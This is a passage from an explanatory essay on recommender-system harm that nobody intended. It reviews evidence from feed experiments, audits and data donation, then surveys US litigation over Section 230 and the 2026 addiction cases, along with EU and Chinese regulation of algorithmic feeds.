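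Even a successful test would not identify the people harmed. Suppose ten of every 100 vulnerable users with this feed develop severe insomnia, and five of those ten would have developed it anyway. The test can't show which five, so a family could accept the result and still not know whether the feed caused their child's insomnia.

### Effects that spread between users

An ordinary randomised test assumes that one person's feed does not affect anyone else in the test, but on a social network it often does. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional election, researchers randomised messages that encouraged people to vote. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, a follow-up by the same team, the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and another 280,000 voted because of its effect on their friends. A study of the direct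 effect alone would have measured less than a fifth of the total effect.

Spillover can also make the two groups more alike. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who switches to a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and passed on. Similarly, a teenager who gives up an app still has friends who use it, and their habits and moods may affect the teenager's own.

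One remedy is to assign whole clusters of connected people to the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that companies have long done this when testing product features, yet the large collaborations between companies and academics on political effects randomised individuals. Randomising by cluster reduces statistical power, because a test of 200 clusters has far fewer independent units than a test that randomises the same people individually.

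Some outcomes can't be seen in individuals. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed consistently makes the overall debate less segregated. The paper contrasts this with Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, which found no significant change in how individuals felt about the two parties. The two results are compatible, since people can be split into separate conversations without liking each other any less.

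### Systems that change during the study

A recommender may change while researchers are studying it. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment on Facebook's feed, compared users given a chronological feed around the 2020 US election with users who kept the normal one. People on the normal feed saw 40.9% less untrustworthy content, which seemed to show that the algorithm protected them from misinformation.

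During the experiment, however, Meta, Facebook's owner, made 63 temporary emergency changes to the feed, some meant to reduce election misinformation. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found that the share of news views on Facebook that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period.

The normal feed had about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed, a reduction of 41%. If the emergency changes had cut the normal feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 59/0.76 = 78 without them, and the everyday algorithm would reduce untrustworthy content by about 22%. This is a rough estimate, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the changes did not cover the whole experiment.

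Guess and colleagues registered their study plans in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. They add that a company that knew it was being studied could change its algorithm to look better, though they do not say that Meta did this.

They could check the result only because Meta had shared a dataset on the links people viewed. As of 2024, Facebook had not updated that dataset since 2022, and X and Reddit had also become less open.

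### Four ways to investigate

Researchers have four main ways to study a recommender, and each provides a different part of the evidence.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet audit | How the system responds to a chosen pattern of behaviour | Whether real people behave that way, and whether it hurts them |
| Data donation | What particular people received | What they would have received, or how they would have fared, with another feed |
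| Outside field experiment | Whether a changed feed changes the volunteers | Effects on rare groups, on whole networks and often on phones |
| Company A/B test | Small effects of real changes on very large numbers of users | Outcomes that the company does not record or publish |

Sock-puppet audits allow closely controlled comparisons. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), automated accounts logged in to Twitter twice a day for about three weeks in November 2022 and each time recorded the first 50 tweets of both the algorithmic and the chronological feed. Because each comparison used the same account at the same time, any difference between the two feeds must come from how Twitter filled and ordered them.

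Researchers can also compare bots with real people. A study of YouTube found that users' own choices could be worse than the recommendations. Its co-author Manoel Ribeiro, quoted in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024), concluded that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they normally do. But such tests, like the audits of Amazon and TikTok, measure exposure, not harm.

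Data donation shows what real people see, but only for those willing to share it. Gauthier and colleagues paid participants extra to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 599 (about 12%) ran it at the end. The extension worked only on desktop computers. People who agree to share their feeds may also differ from those who refuse.

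Outside experimenters often depend on browser extensions too. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month experiment for which 17,095 people installed one. The researchers could analyse 9,386 of them and received 3,739 responses to the final survey. The people who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed, but the extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

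A company faces few of these limits. It could put 3 million people in each group, randomise by cluster, cover every device and continue for years.

### Asking what the system would have recommended

When an auditor finds a narrow or unpleasant feed, the algorithm may not be the cause. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when the service suggests others. The feed is narrow because the user's taste is narrow, but a measure of variety would give it the same poor score as a feed that had kept someone from finding other videos.

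They therefore separate three things that produce a recommendation, which they write as A(D, τ). D is the training data from all users, τ (tau) is the history of the person in question, and A is the algorithm. Most audits examine only the output. Akpinar and colleagues propose changing one input and seeing how the output responds, in three steps:

1. Choose which changes to allow, such as altering up to ten of a person's ratings.
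2. Choose the outcome, which in their paper is the next item the system recommends.
3. Define a measure that compares the outcomes under the different changes.

One such measure, which they take from earlier work, is reachability. It is the highest probability of getting a certain item that a person could achieve by changing a limited number of their own ratings:

reachability of item k = max over allowed histories τ′ of P(the system recommends k, given τ′)

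Suppose the dog lover has a 1% chance of seeing a football video next. If changing some set of ten ratings could raise this to 40%, the person could get football videos fairly easily, and the narrow feed probably reflects their taste. If no set of ten changes could raise it above 2%, the system would be keeping them where they are. The lantern in the earlier example of five shoppers is an extreme case, with a reachability of zero. Nobody had bought it, so no change to Eve's other purchases could lead the system to suggest it.

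Their new measure, stability, changes other people's data and leaves the person's own history alone:

stability = max over allowed datasets D′ of distance(A(D, τ), A(D′, τ))

Despite the name, a high value means that a person's recommendations are unstable. In that example, removing one shopper, Ana, would change Eve's recommendation from a clear choice of a camp stove to a tie between the stove and a novel. The auditor has to decide what counts as a large distance. Replacing one breed of dog with another is presumably a much smaller change than replacing a dog with a political speech. If a few strangers can greatly change what someone sees, a small group could also do so on purpose.

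These measures can help show whether the algorithm or the user is responsible for a feed, but they have limits. Reachability describes the best set of changes, which a real person might never find, so Akpinar and colleagues suggest that an average over possible changes may sometimes be more useful. Both measures cover only the next recommendation, not months of feedback. Measuring stability also requires retraining the system on altered data, which outsiders can't do with a service such as TikTok. Finally, a feed may harm a person even if they could easily have changed it.

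### Experiments that found little or no effect

Researchers have tested political effects more thoroughly than most other possible harms of feeds. They commonly study affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The largest experiments came from a collaboration between Meta and academics during the 2020 US election. In one of them, Guess and colleagues moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the services and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though the amount of uncivil content fell on Facebook. Their polarisation, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not change significantly.

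*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For half of them, Facebook reduced posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, from about 54% of what they saw to 36%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

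The study behind this null result had enough participants to detect an average effect on affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations within its sample, but it could still have missed a large effect on a few people. If the change had moved 1% of people by a whole standard deviation and nobody else, the average would have moved by only 0.01 standard deviations. The researchers looked for such groups by political views, digital literacy and other traits, and none of 272 subgroup estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests. However, a vulnerable 1% would have been only about 117 of the roughly 11,700 people on each side, and the researchers may not have recorded the trait that set them apart.

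In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of a changing platform by building their own. Nearly 9,000 people took part in four experiments on a site that resembled YouTube. The videos concerned gun control and the minimum wage, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, an account by CSSLab, the University of Pennsylvania lab that created the site. In three of the experiments, some people got recommendations that mostly matched the politics of the video they had just watched, while others got an even mix. The fourth showed people a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos. The effects on opinions were limited, although conservatives moved slightly to the right. People watched for 23 minutes on average, so the result concerns a single sitting.

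### Experiments that found one

Piccardi and colleagues changed how many of the posts most likely to cause hostility people saw, rather than changing exposure to everything from one political side. A language model scored political posts on eight features, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence or undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features made up 10.6% of the average participant's feed. For a week in the summer of 2024, the researchers moved these posts far down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants, added more of them for others, and left the remaining participants' feeds unchanged.

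People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (−4.79 to −0.17). Both estimates are only just distinguishable from zero, but they point in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, which supports them. The effects on anger and sadness were significant only while people were scrolling. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising the size of the effect, because the study took place in a heated election season among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

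Stray and colleagues tested five other ways of ordering feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Some ranked constructive posts higher, and others added news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, they reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap on the thermometer by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

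These results are compatible with the Meta studies because the experimenters changed different things. A chronological feed removes some uncivil posts but adds political ones, and these effects might cancel out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that Piccardi's team found a larger effect partly because it altered the posts directly, which left less room for spillover.

The newest experiment on X's own algorithm offers another explanation. Before the experiment, 24% of participants used the chronological feed and 76% used the algorithmic one, so Gauthier and colleagues could study switching in both directions. Turning the algorithm on made opinions more conservative, moving a combined index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, while turning it off had almost no effect.

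The accounts people followed may explain the difference. With the algorithm on, people began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off could therefore show no effect, even if the algorithm had changed people's views years before. This explanation is uncertain, because people who choose a chronological feed may react differently for reasons nobody measured. A change of opinion is not a harm in itself, but a harmful change could persist in the same way.

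### What a few weeks can rule out

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short experiments of this kind to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. A short test can even suggest the opposite of the true effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial might make smoking look healthy.

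Slow effects also start out too small to measure. Suppose a feed lowers wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations a year. After ten years the loss would be 0.5, a medium-sized effect by the usual rule of thumb, but after seven weeks it would be only about 0.007. For an outcome measured in standard deviations, the earlier sample-size rule becomes n ≈ 16/δ², so detecting the seven-week loss would take roughly 350,000 people per group. The study by Gauthier and colleagues had fewer than 5,000 people in total.

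A null result from such a study can rule out a large, fast effect on the average person, which is useful because many popular claims about feeds describe one. But it isn't evidence of slow harm, because we would expect the same result whether the feed did slow damage or none. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect most of these problems to push estimates towards zero, although they accept that some could exaggerate an effect. That is a reason to distrust small estimates, but it doesn't show how large the true effect is.

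Some findings count mildly against a large hidden effect. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the results depended on how many years people had been on Facebook. If such effects kept growing, one might also expect longer experiments to find larger changes, but Stray and colleagues' six-month experiment did not find a larger change in polarisation than Piccardi and colleagues' one-week experiment. Both comparisons are weak, because long-standing users might be equally slow to change back and the two experiments altered feeds in different ways.

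Other kinds of evidence cover longer periods but are less specific about the cause. Facebook reached different college campuses at different times, and researchers have used those dates to estimate its effect on students' mental health. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports that experiments paying people to leave Facebook temporarily have found an average rise in wellbeing of 0.05 standard deviations. Both approaches measure the effect of the whole service, including messages from friends and comparisons with classmates, so they can't isolate the recommender. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users, whom a feed has not yet had time to change. Only the companies can easily find new users on the day they join.

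## How does the law deal with harm that nobody intended?

Much of the law does not require proof that a company meant to hurt anyone. Courts and regulators can act on several grounds, each of which requires different proof.

| What someone has to show | Examples | How well it suits side-effect harm |
|---|---|---|
| The company aimed at the harm or knew it was practically certain | Fraud, most serious crimes | Badly, because nobody aimed at it |
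| A reasonable company would have foreseen the harm and taken more care | Negligence, many claims of defective design | Well, if the claimant can prove the cause |
| The practice has a harmful effect | Public nuisance, part of the EU's AI Act | Well on paper, but the effect is hard to prove |
| The company did not properly assess or reduce a risk | The EU's Digital Services Act | Well, because nobody has to prove an injury |

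### Intent and knowledge

Laws that require proof of intent suit adversarial harm, such as a seller using fake accounts, because payments and messages can reveal the plan. They are harder to apply to a feed that keeps people awake. Its makers chose ranking weights and a metric for their A/B tests, and those choices show only that they wanted people to watch for longer.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for helping Islamic State, partly by recommending its posts. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It reasoned that their algorithms matched the group's posts with likely viewers just as they matched everything else, and that this was not knowing and substantial help with an attack. Treating all content alike is one source of side-effect harm, but in this case it helped the companies'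 defence.

Many legal systems treat a result as intended if the person who caused it knew it was practically certain. A company whose service has 100 million users may be practically certain that its feed will harm somebody. But a car maker is just as certain that some of its cars will be in fatal crashes, and few people would say it intends the deaths. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, suggests that this kind of intent should cover only harm that is almost certain to reach a particular person, or someone in a small group in one place. That would exclude harm spread thinly over millions of strangers.

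### Negligence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty, that it fell short, and that this caused an injury the law should compensate. The company's motive doesn't matter, but whether it could have foreseen the harm does. Judges often leave that question to a jury, as Washington's Supreme Court did in the suits against Amazon.

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

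B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. In the earlier example, a feed gives 50,000 of its 100 million users severe insomnia each year, so P is 0.0005. If each case does $2,000 worth of damage, P × L is $1 per user, or $100 million in total. A company that could prevent all of this by giving up $30 million in revenue would be careless not to. If prevention cost $300 million, the company would not be liable under the formula. Juries usually hear a less mathematical instruction. A company that has never measured its users' sleep doesn't know P, but it can still be liable if a reasonable company would have found out.

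Causation is often the harder part. A claimant in a civil case normally has to show that the feed more likely than not caused their own injury. If all they have is a study of people like them, the usual estimate is:

probability that the feed caused it = (R − 1) / R

R is the risk with the feed divided by the risk without it. In the insomnia example, the feed doubled vulnerable users' risk from 5% to 10%, so R is 2 and the probability that the feed caused a given user's insomnia is exactly 50%. That is just short of "more likely than not", so on this evidence alone every vulnerable user with insomnia could lose, even though the feed injured half of them. If R were 3, the probability would be 67% and they could all win.

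Claimants usually have evidence about their own case as well as an average. Medical records might show that the insomnia began soon after a teenager joined the service, and viewing records might show what the teenager watched at night. Some courts ask whether the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the injury, which can be easier to prove. The formula also overlooks people who would have become ill anyway, but later or less severely.

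### Defective design and public nuisance

A claim of defective design concerns the product more than its makers' conduct. In many American states, a design is defective if it creates foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. Claimants against a video service might propose, as an alternative, a feed that pauses after an hour or stops at midnight. They don't have to prove that anyone wanted users to lose sleep, but they may have to persuade the court that an app is a "product", because this area of law developed around physical goods such as cars and ladders.

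Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a public right, such as public health or the use of a road. Governments usually bring these claims, and American states have used them against makers of opioids and lead paint. The state can describe damage to a whole population instead of proving each person's injury, and a judge can order the company to fix the problem or pay for fixing it. Such claims suit harm that is slight for most people and serious for a few. Critics reply that almost anything unpopular could become a nuisance. States also differ on how much fault they require.

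### Section 230

American law gives online services an unusual defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a defamatory video, the victim can sue the user but generally not the site.

Congress passed Section 230 before feeds like TikTok's existed, and courts disagree about how it applies to recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that choosing which posts to show people is part of publishing them, which Section 230 protects, even when an algorithm does the choosing. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had tried a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The court held that the recommendations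 were TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect.

Other plaintiffs try to avoid the problem by suing over a product's design instead of the videos it shows. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a speeding car sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the case proceed because the claim concerned Snap's design and not anybody's post. A complaint about endless scrolling resembles this one. But a recommender's job is to choose what to show, and a complaint that the feed chose too many sad videos is closer to a complaint about publishing.

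On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected an appeal in which Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok relied on Section 230. Thousands of lawsuits accusing the companies of encouraging addictive use can therefore go ahead, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. They include claims by 29 state attorneys general, as MediaPost's *Meta, TikTok Must Face State 'Addiction' Claims, Appeals Court Says* (2026) reported. The court ruled before any trial in these cases, so it did not decide whether the companies harmed anyone.

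### Verdicts against Meta and YouTube

Two courts made findings in 2026, neither in a case against TikTok. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The Los Angeles claimant, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to the services as a child. The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

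The jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive, and in June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta appealed in July. The verdict concerns one person and the design of whole services, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the recommender or how common such harm is.

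In early August a New Mexico judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance in the state. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to introduce safety measures for young users, according to CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026). New Mexico has also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate case about data privacy.

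### Settlements and the Alabama case

Most of the other cases ended before a jury could decide them. A 15-year-old Florida boy who had used social media since he was eight brought the second test case in Los Angeles. YouTube settled with him in June, and TikTok settled a week later on confidential terms (Stan, 2026, *TikTok settles second addiction case*). Snap settled too, and the boy then dropped his claim against Meta days before the trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Snap settled another case at the start of November, a few days after Meta did and two days before opening statements (Kitson, 2026, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*).

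Alabama's case was to be the first against TikTok to reach trial. The state alleged that the algorithm pushed young users towards increasingly intense videos about violence and self-harm, contributing to a steep rise in emergency visits for self-harm. It also accused TikTok of misleading app stores about how well it limited sexual and violent content. TikTok answered that it had prioritised teenagers' safety and that Section 230 protected it, according to Claims Journal's *First US Trial Against TikTok to Test Claims* (2026).

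No court tested these claims, because TikTok settled on 25 September, three days before the trial was due to begin. It agreed to pay at least $100 million, according to Huamani (2026) in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, puts the initial payment at $116.2 million. Alabama will receive another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok.

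Teenagers in Alabama will have a limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and six in the morning. They will also see prompts to take a break after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. Most of these terms restrict how long teenagers can watch and don't change the ranking. The main exception is the option of a feed that isn't personalised, which helps only those who choose it.

Meta's settlement is far larger. In August the company agreed to pay 47 states, Washington, D.C., and several territories at least $12 billion, change its products for teenagers, and accept extensive audits. It did not admit wrongdoing. Texas made a separate deal for $1 billion, and Florida is still in court.

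Meta will pay a further $5 billion if its competitors accept similar terms. The condition addresses a problem, since a service that makes its feed less absorbing may lose users to one that doesn't. But Keller found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose particular rules on its rivals. The arrangement gives the states a financial reason to spread Meta's terms, whether or not those terms protect teenagers well.

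Settlements can bring money and changes sooner than years of appeals would, but they leave the public with less evidence, which is a considerable loss when outsiders can barely measure the harm. Claims Journal reported that TikTok had settled every earlier case selected for trial against it and had tried to seal or redact court records, which kept much about its operations out of view.

### A safety button that allegedly did nothing

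Some evidence has come out anyway. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024. In August 2026 she filed an amended complaint under seal, which a judge later ordered released. Its main new allegation, described in Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026), is that throughout 2023 TikTok ran "placebo" tests on thousands of users, including children, who tried to use safety tools. One tool, Algo Refresh, is supposed to reset a person's recommendations. Some users allegedly received a version that left their feeds unchanged, so that TikTok could measure how the real one affected viewing time and advertising revenue.

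According to the complaint, a product manager on TikTok's Digital Well-being team objected in writing that "this feature is about algorithm transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". New York says the tests continued. TikTok rejects the allegations, and no court has decided the case. The company says it regularly tests new features, as most companies do, to understand how they work in the real world.

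If the allegations are true, the case would change because TikTok would have intended to mislead its users, much like a shop that hides a paid placement. A company intends whatever it uses as a means, and a placebo test works only if people believe the button is real. The test didn't require anyone to see upsetting videos, so any distress would still be a side effect, but a member of TikTok's own staff would have given the company reason to expect it. A jury could see that as recklessness, which in many states allows punitive damages. The false button could also support a claim of deception, which often doesn't require proof that anybody became ill.

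One employee's message does not show what the company's leaders knew. New York would also have to establish who read it, what they understood and who chose to continue.

TikTok's point about testing is reasonable, because a company can't tell whether a safety feature works without comparing people who have it with people who don't. But it can usually make that comparison without a fake button, by offering the feature to some users before others.

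According to an internal review that Bloomberg obtained, TikTok kept a control group of about 10% of its users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin (2026) recounts this in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* and reports that US senators have demanded answers. The review does not establish that the changes would have saved him. Whether such a test is fair depends largely on what the company already knew. Withholding a feature while nobody knows whether it helps is ordinary research, but continuing to withhold it after the results show a benefit is much harder to defend.

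### The EU's duty to look for risks

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how the largest services manage risk. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok and Amazon's shop. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from their design, their algorithms or the way people use them. These risks include any "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on public health, on children and on people's physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

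A regulator can therefore act without identifying a victim or a motive, but it has to show that the company assessed a risk poorly or did too little about it. Platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit and offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Article 40 gives outside researchers a right to both public and internal platform data. Qualifying researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU, that the researcher is independent of commercial interests, and that the data will be secure. The regulator then sends the platform a formal request, and the platform has 15 days to seek changes if it lacks the data or if disclosure would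 endanger security or trade secrets.

Researchers' route to companies' internal data opened in October 2025. Detailed rules from the European Commission, the EU's executive, list A/B test results among the data that researchers might request, so outsiders could in principle learn what a company's own experiments found. They can't require the company to run a new experiment or hand over data it never recorded, such as data on users' sleep. Researchers' access to public data has also met resistance, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing it.

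### The Commission's findings on TikTok

The Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February it criticised addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised feed. It argued that constantly rewarding people with new videos can put them into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called this "categorically false". The second set, in July, concerned the protection of minors.

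Preliminary findings are the Commission's case against a company, not its final decision. TikTok may inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides, and the November coverage of the third set of findings reported no final decision on addictive design. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025. A fine of 6% of that amount would be about $11 billion.

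The third set, published on 6 November, concerns the recommendations themselves. The more a person interacts with one kind of video, the more of it they receive. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that this can damage mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told journalists that they knew of no regulator that had taken such action before.

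Martin reports that investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules to examine repetition rather than content. They spent two and a half years obtaining internal documents and analysing about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that TikTok's efforts to break up repetitive sequences were ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what people explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time.

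Officials said they had not needed the algorithm, which suggests that regulators can examine a feed by observing its behaviour. The officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't tune their systems to pass. That is sensible for enforcement, but it means outside researchers can't yet check the results.

### Can companies assess their own risks?

The Act relies heavily on companies to assess their own risks, and a company has little reason to find that its most profitable feature is dangerous. TikTok's 2025 risk assessment concedes that recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm them even when every video follows the rules. But Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, argues that the rest of the assessment makes this risk hard to evaluate.

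TikTok gives a single risk rating to a category that covers repetitive videos, long sessions, dangerous challenges and comparison with other people. It rates that risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Part of the evidence for the improvement is the number of videos it removed for breaking rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. That number doesn't measure whether the feed has become less repetitive. TikTok also doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates, and it measures its user controls by how many people use them, not by whether they help.

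Self-assessment still has some value as evidence. Once a company has written down that repeated exposure may harm people, it can hardly claim later that the harm was unforeseeable, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the assessment vague. Independent audits and the Commission's tests are the main checks on that vagueness, and the November findings show that the Commission is willing to reject a company's account. Isola's own standard is useful because it is based on whether the safeguards reduce how often, and for how long, people receive sequences that are harmful because they repeat.

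### "Objective" or "effect" in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act appears at first to go further. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain manipulative AI systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The word "effect" seems to cover harm that is only a side effect, and the Act's preamble confirms that a provider need not intend to cause significant harm.

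The ban is much narrower than that phrase suggests, because several conditions have to hold together:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

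In the case of Nora, the teenager whose feed filled with sad videos because she lingered on them, a regulator could perhaps show harm but would struggle with the first condition. Ranking videos by viewing time isn't subliminal, and to call it "purposefully" manipulative the regulator may have to show intent, which the word "effect" seemed to make unnecessary. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission softens this requirement by accepting that a system may learn manipulative techniques that no human designed. Even so, the third condition requires showing what would have happened otherwise, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to establish.

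A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It doesn't require a purposefully manipulative technique, so it fits children's feeds better. It might cover Nora because of her age, but a bad week at school would not be enough to bring an adult under it. A regulator would also have to show that the feed exploited the vulnerability, not just that it responded to it. For a large company, fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

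### China's rules

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since March 2022. Companies may not build models that breach law or ethics by leading users into addiction or excessive spending. They must regularly review their algorithms and the results, and give users a convenient way to turn off personalised recommendations. The rules also add protections for minors and require services that can influence public opinion to file details of their algorithms with the government.

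These duties resemble the EU's in addressing design and effects, but they also require companies to promote "mainstream" values. The same powers that might reduce compulsive viewing therefore also help the state control what people see. The rules themselves allow fines of only up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), although other laws allow heavier penalties.

### Objections from free expression

Choosing what to show people is close to what an editor does. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the claimants' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects, which in effect strips Section 230 of its force without repealing it. It also argues that experts reject the verdicts' assumptions about addiction. Techdirt has criticized Meta too, accusing it of putting growth before users' safety.

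The argument about editing is stronger for some features than for others. A judge can order a pause after an hour whatever the user was watching, but an order to show fewer sad videos depends on the videos' content. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment protects platforms when they curate feeds according to their own standards. It did not decide whether that protection covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A feed ranked purely by viewing time might therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that reflects its makers' view of what deserves attention.

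A claimant does not have to prove that heavy use is a clinical addiction, only that the design injured them. But the evidence on harm is weak, which is a good reason to be cautious about extending one verdict to thousands of other people.

Keller argues that the First Amendment would bar many of the rules that states want, but that a private settlement can achieve the same result without giving users, including children, a chance to challenge it. The companies' agreement to the terms only partly answers this concern, because users have their own interest in what they can read and watch.

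The EU has more freedom to regulate in this area, but there too, a platform facing a large fine could suppress every video that mentions mental illness, including videos that help people recover. The Commission's emphasis on repetition reduces this risk, because a service can space videos out without removing any.

### Vague duties and useful personalisation

Companies also complain that engineers can't work out what to build from duties such as "effective mitigation". TikTok can't know in advance whether five sad videos in an hour are acceptable and ten are not. A precise rule would be easier to follow, but it could soon be out of date, since X alone has changed its ranking code several times this year. A limit set for TikTok might also make no sense for an online shop. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, which draws on Amnesty's research, Dittmer (2026)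 calls for clear, binding rules on design instead of quick fixes.

The EU is moving some way towards such rules. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Engineers could follow that more easily than a duty to reduce systemic risk, but the word "solely" leaves a large loophole, because a company might add one survey answer to a formula with sixty predictions and say that it had complied.

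Personalisation is also useful, and crude limits, such as a ban on personalised ranking, could make services worse. On Spotify, personalised suggestions led more people to try podcasts. Facebook users saw more untrustworthy content when researchers gave them a chronological feed.

None of the EU measures described here does that. The Digital Services Act requires an optional alternative, and the Commission's proposed remedy for TikTok would keep the feed personal but change the signals it uses. An option protects only those who select it, and the people who have the most trouble leaving a feed may be the least likely to switch. Changing the default would reach far more of them, but it would also affect many people for whom the old feed worked well.

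## Can a recommender be built to cause less of this harm?

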